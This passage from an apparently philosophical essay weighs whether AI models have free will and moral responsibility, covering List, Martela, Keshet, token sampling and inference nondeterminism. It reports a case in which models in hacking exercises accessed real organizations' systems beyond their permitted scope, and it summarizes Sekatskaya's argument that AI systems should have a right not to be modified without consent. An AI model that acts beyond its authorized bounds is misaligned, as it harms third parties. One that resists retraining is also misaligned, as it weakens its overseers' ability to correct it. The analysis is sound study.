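- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

An AI system's alternatives only have to be open at the level of agency, as in List's account of human choice, so a deterministic algorithm underneath doesn't rule them out. List ascribes free will to the whole system, not to the computer that runs it, just as we ascribe it to a person and not to her brain.

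List decides whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to describe it in these terms. He adapts this test from Dennett, who held that anything we can usefully predict by treating it as an agent *is* an agent. For List, a successful explanation is only evidence of agency, just as a driving license is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to.

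A chess computer seems to pass this test too easily, because we can describe it as considering the legal moves and choosing the one it rates highest. List denies that it has free will. He thinks we should ascribe free will only where the description in terms of choice is clearly better, and we can also describe the computer as a machine with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. The program does have what McCarthy calls simple free will, because it compares the results of its moves.

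List's verdict is less secure than it looks. Nobody could write out the rule for every chess position, so in practice the rule has to be "play the move with the highest score", which brings back the comparison of options. List concedes in a footnote that someone might argue this.

List's test also depends on which explanations are practical for people. He would ascribe free will to a system so complex that people can only practically explain it in terms of choices. If researchers later found a simple mechanical explanation, the system would not have changed, so List would have to say that it never had free will and that the earlier evidence was misleading. This position is consistent, but it makes any verdict about today's models provisional.

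List rejects three further requirements that people often add:

- Unpredictability. *Free will as structured unpredictability* defines free will as a capacity for choice "beyond deterministic prediction". List replies that his friends can predict he will order a non-alcoholic drink, because they know his preferences, and the choice is still his.
- Acting without a prompt. Many systems do nothing until somebody gives them a task. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is only dormant, and he imagines a drone that guards a coastline for long periods and handles threats nobody had listed in advance.
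- Consciousness. List thinks a system could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, and that something could have experiences without choosing anything.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List, cites a 2015 study by Shepherd in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. This shows that people associate free will with consciousness, but it doesn't show that choosing requires experience.

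### Martela and Keshet

List doesn't say whether any existing system has free will. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that agents combining a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans already have "functional free will". According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone called Spitenik. He says we have to assume that such agents have free will if we want to understand and predict what they do.

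Martela contrasts functional free will with "physical" free will. List dislikes this distinction because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate, and he thinks free will isn't a physical property at all. Voyager is a more useful example than the fictional drone, because nobody can test an explanation of the drone's behavior.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches the opposite conclusion about language models:

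1. Only agents who can commit themselves to what they do are morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is what free will amounts to, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither such thoughts nor such ownership, so they lack free will.
5. So they are not morally responsible.

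Keshet explains the second step with a thermometer. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, but it isn't *mistaken*, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. He thinks a language model's output, like the reading, means something only to the people who use it.

| Question | List | Martela | Keshet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a good explanation in terms of beliefs and goals evidence that a system really has them? | Yes | Yes, in the functional sense | No, it only helps us predict the system |
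| Does free will require actions the system can own as commitments? | No | No | Yes |
| Do current language-model systems have free will? | Left open | Yes, if they are agents like Voyager | No |
| Is free will enough for moral responsibility? | No, it also takes moral understanding | No | The agency it consists in is necessary for responsibility |

The disagreement is partly verbal. List could agree with Keshet that today's models are not morally responsible, and Keshet could agree that a model has what List calls alternatives. But they do disagree about whether a model has beliefs and goals of its own.

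Keshet's case for the fourth step relies heavily on how the models work. Because they learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, he concludes that they pick up statistical patterns without grasping any meaning. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks such arguments confuse what training rewards with the mechanism a model develops to earn the reward. Predicting text well may require an internal model of what the text is about. List would add that people have beliefs even though a description of their neurons doesn't mention any.

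Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. That is true when a model learns to predict human text, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. This doesn't give a model commitments, but it means that next-token prediction is only part of how models learn to behave.

He has a better argument about consistency. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. Someone who did this all the time would hardly count as committed to anything. Researchers can test for this failure, so they don't have to infer it from the architecture. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that we need to look at both a system's architecture and its behavior to judge whether it is an agent,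 and that seems right here.

### How a model samples its output

Keshet's title refers to the random step in producing text. At each point a language model gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If sᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the *temperature*, then:

p(i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σ e^(sⱼ/T)

The sum runs over all the possible tokens. Suppose the text so far is "At the meeting, Ruth kept" and only three words can follow:

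| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| silent | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| talking | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Lowering the temperature favors the likeliest word. At a temperature of 0, the program simply takes the word with the highest score.

At higher temperatures the program draws a number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number below 0.665 gives "quiet", a number from 0.665 up to 0.910 gives "silent", and anything higher gives "talking". The number usually comes from a pseudo-random generator. The small generator described earlier turns a seed of 7 into 6. Its numbers run from 0 to 15, so the program divides by 16 and gets 0.375, which makes the next word "quiet". A seed of 8 gives 11, which becomes about 0.69 after the division, so the next word is "silent".

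Fixing the seed therefore makes the text repeatable, as long as the probabilities also come out the same every time. In practice they often don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the large model Qwen3-235B was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the seed makes no difference. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

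The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which token has the highest score. When the researchers made the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of this fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

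LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work in SGLang, a program for running language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, besides batch size, the number or version of the processors can change the answers. In models that write out their reasoning, a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of thought.

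None of this is indeterminism in the philosophical sense. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server is deterministic, because the same set of requests always produces the same outputs. Its behavior looks random to each user only because she can't see the other users' requests. Her request is only part of the complete state, like the solar system in Hoefer's example of Mary and the bright star.

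### Would real chance make a model free?

Engineers could replace the pseudo-random generator with a device that measures radioactive decay, which may involve real chance. They could then test van Inwagen's replay argument by restoring a model to the same state a thousand times and recording whether it lies or tells the truth. If the model gave the honest answer a probability of 53 percent each time, the share of honest answers would almost certainly be close to 53 percent. The program guarantees this ratio, so Buchak's objection that nothing guarantees one for Alice does not apply here. What the model says in the next replay looks like a matter of chance, as van Inwagen feared.

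Whether this chance would meet a libertarian's requirements depends on the theory:

- Strict noncausal theories: no, because the model's calculations are among the causes of what it writes.
- Chance before the decision: possibly. A random draw could settle whether some consideration appears in the model's written reasoning, and everything after that could be deterministic. This closely resembles Mele's proposal about which beliefs come to mind.
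- Chance at the moment of choice: possibly. Until the draw, the model's reasons, if it has any, would favor an answer without guaranteeing it.
- Kane's self-forming actions: no. Kane thinks the chance has to arise from the agent's own inner conflict, whereas the sampler makes a draw for every token, including the second half of a long word.
- Agent causation: no. A random draw doesn't give the system a special power to cause its decisions.

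Where the answer is "possibly", the model would also need beliefs, reasons and the ability to recognize moral considerations. Compatibilists require these too. The radioactive device does nothing to provide them, and it wouldn't noticeably change how the model behaves. A libertarian who accepts one of these two theories has to say that replacing the device with a good pseudo-random generator could take away a system's free will. Some would accept this, since they say much the same about people. But this implication adds to the appeal of Keshet's view that randomness adds indeterminacy but not authorship.

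### Responding to reasons: an illustration

Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control is easier to apply to a machine, because it concerns how the mechanism behind an action would respond to different reasons. We mostly have to guess this about people, but researchers can return a language model to the same point, change the evidence and see how it responds.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published in September 2026. During hacking exercises, several models had broken into real organizations' systems. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to it. Anthropic wanted to know why the models misbehaved and wasn't testing a theory of responsibility, so the case serves here only as an illustration. The researchers restarted three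 of the models partway through the original records, with and without changes:

| Model | Change | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | Accessed or attacked the real company's system in 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | More evidence that the company was real | Did so in 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | Did so in 23%, almost always only reading |
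| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Did so in 0% |
| An internal research model | None | Backed off in 5.5% |
| An internal research model | The company made to look fictitious | Backed off in 0% |
| An internal research model | A statement in its reasoning that the target was real | Backed off in 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | Stopped in 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in bounds, just before it acted | Stopped in 90% |
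| Claude Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |

Opus 4.7 showed the most sensible pattern. It had already described the company as real and assumed the exercise covered it, so more evidence that the company was real gave it no new reason to stop. Evidence that it lacked permission did give it a reason, and it held back more often when the prohibition was clearer.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. When given stronger evidence at one decision point, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet always stopped it from following its original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of reruns.

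Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism to act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible case, and all three models easily meet that condition. Sekatskaya relies on the same condition when she says that current models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. But Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to *recognize* reasons in a pattern that makes sense. A rule about which systems are in bounds is just as good a reason three turns later, yet it stopped Mythos 5 less than half as often.

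When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of its actions one at a time, they judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the incident, the original model clearly recognized such evidence in about 1 percent of its steps. If the same mechanism operated in both cases, it could recognize the evidence but usually failed to during the incident. If a model deep into a long task runs on a different mechanism, that mechanism barely recognized the evidence. Fischer and Ravizza have no rule for deciding between these descriptions. McKenna raised the same problem about the addict Brown.

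The reruns also bear on List's condition of causal control. A belief controls an action only if changing the belief would change the action. For the internal research model, a statement that its target was real or simulated completely changed what it did. Mythos 5's stated belief changed, but its behavior mostly didn't, so its repeated claim to be in a simulation probably didn't control its actions. Its goal of finishing the task may have controlled them instead. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives it. The reruns also started in the middle of misbehavior, and other models graded most of the results.

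Keshet argues that models fail even compatibilist conditions because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what they do. Opus 4.7's response to the notices suggests this contrast is too simple, since its behavior depended on what the notices meant. Keshet could answer that the model responded to the notices without recognizing them as reasons, but he would then have to say what a model would do differently if it did recognize them as reasons.

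### Is training predetermination by design?

Even a system that responds well to reasons would have values that somebody else chose. Training fixes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. The weights, the input and the random draws together determine what it writes. So earlier conditions partly predetermine its behavior, as they do a person's. Predetermination by *design* also requires that somebody chose the training in order to produce that behavior.

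Developers secure some tendencies much as Mele's goddess Diana secured the event she wanted. If a model is rude in testing, they adjust the training until it is polite, so its politeness is designed. But they can't calculate each act in advance, as Diana did. Sekatskaya stresses that engineers write the training algorithm, while the model's concepts and rules develop during training. Anthropic says its testing before release gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as in these incidents, and it couldn't find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Nobody designed the model to carry out those break-ins, whatever determined them.

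The replies to manipulation arguments have different implications for a system like this:

- On the hard-line reply, it doesn't matter who chose an agent's values. A system that met every other compatibilist condition would be responsible for what it did.
- On Fischer and Ravizza's view, the system must have come to see itself as answerable in an appropriate way. Training it to say "I take responsibility" would not be enough, though a long experience of seeing its choices affect people might be.
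- On Deery and Nahmias's view, the source of an act is whatever it depends on most reliably. The developers would then be the source of the politeness they worked to secure, but not of the break-ins. This has the odd result that a system could be more responsible for its accidental faults than for its intended virtues.
- Pereboom would see no relevant difference between the system and an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and would deny that either deserves blame in the basic sense.

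Sekatskaya offers her own soft-line reply. She thinks an agent has a *personality frame*, made up of its basic reasoning abilities, stable preferences and higher-order goals. The agent changes freely if the change comes from within and fits this frame. If developers overwrite the frame from outside, they manipulate the agent. She concludes that the usual methods of training and control amount to coercion and manipulation for any system capable of real agency. She also argues that such systems should have a right not to be modified without their consent.

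The personality frame gives her a principled way to distinguish learning from brainwashing, but it supports less than she concludes. A model's first training can't violate its frame, because that training creates the frame. By her account, only future models will have stable frames, so retraining today's models doesn't overwrite a stable frame either.

Outside intervention can also make an agent respond to reasons better. Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Parents and teachers do something similar for children, who don't consent to most of it. An account of manipulation should therefore consider both where a change came from and whether it leaves the agent better or worse at recognizing reasons.

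### What each purpose requires

People want a theory of AI agency for different purposes, and these don't all require the same kind of control:

| Purpose | What it requires | Does determinism matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a system does | Beliefs and goals that make a difference to its behavior | No |
| Building a planner | A model in which the system's output can vary | No |
| Assigning responsibility for harm | For the system, responsiveness to reasons, including moral ones. For the developer, control over training and use, and the ability to foresee harm | No, but being able to repeat a run helps investigators |
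| Deciding whether a system deserves blame in the basic sense | Whatever control basic desert requires | Incompatibilists say yes, compatibilists say no |

*Explaining behavior.* We can explain why Opus 4.7 attacked the company by saying that it was trying to complete its exercise and assumed it had permission. This explanation also lets us predict that a clear prohibition would stop it. List thinks such explanations presuppose alternatives, because we ask why a self-driving car failed to stop *rather than* stopping. But we also ask why a lamp stayed off rather than lighting up, without thinking the lamp had a choice. The explanation requires List's conditions of agency and causal control, but it requires his condition of alternatives only in the weak sense that the system would have acted differently if its beliefs or goals had been different.

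The kind of "can" that McCarthy and Hayes defined is enough for building a planner. A planner may need some randomness to explore unfamiliar actions or stop an opponent from predicting its moves, but a pseudo-random generator provides it, as long as the opponent doesn't learn the seed.

*Assigning responsibility.* In Aalto University's article, Martela says that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. Keshet thinks it stays with the people who design, deploy and use these systems. Martela's wording suggests that the developer loses whatever responsibility the system takes on. But the system's responsibility wouldn't automatically reduce the developer's, just as Diana's guilt wouldn't automatically reduce Ernie's.

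In the Anthropic case, the exercises were mistakenly connected to the internet, the prompts didn't say which systems were in bounds, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. These facts are relevant to how responsible the company and its testing partner are, whether or not the models are responsible too. If developers could reduce their share of the responsibility by showing that a model responds to reasons, they would benefit from making it more capable of doing harm on its own initiative.

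Holding the *system* responsible might mean only that people explain to it what it did wrong and expect it to do better. That makes sense to the extent that the system remembers and responds to these explanations. It would make little sense for Mythos 5, which often ignored a reminder after three turns.

*Deserved blame.* Determinism matters to deserved blame if incompatibilists are right, and replacing the random number generator would not satisfy most of them. Consciousness may matter as well. List can leave consciousness out of his account of free will because he wants to explain behavior. But people who believe in basic desert usually think that wrongdoers, like the murderer on Pereboom's island, deserve to feel guilty or to suffer. A system that feels nothing can't suffer, so it couldn't get what it deserved in that sense, even if it met List's three conditions.
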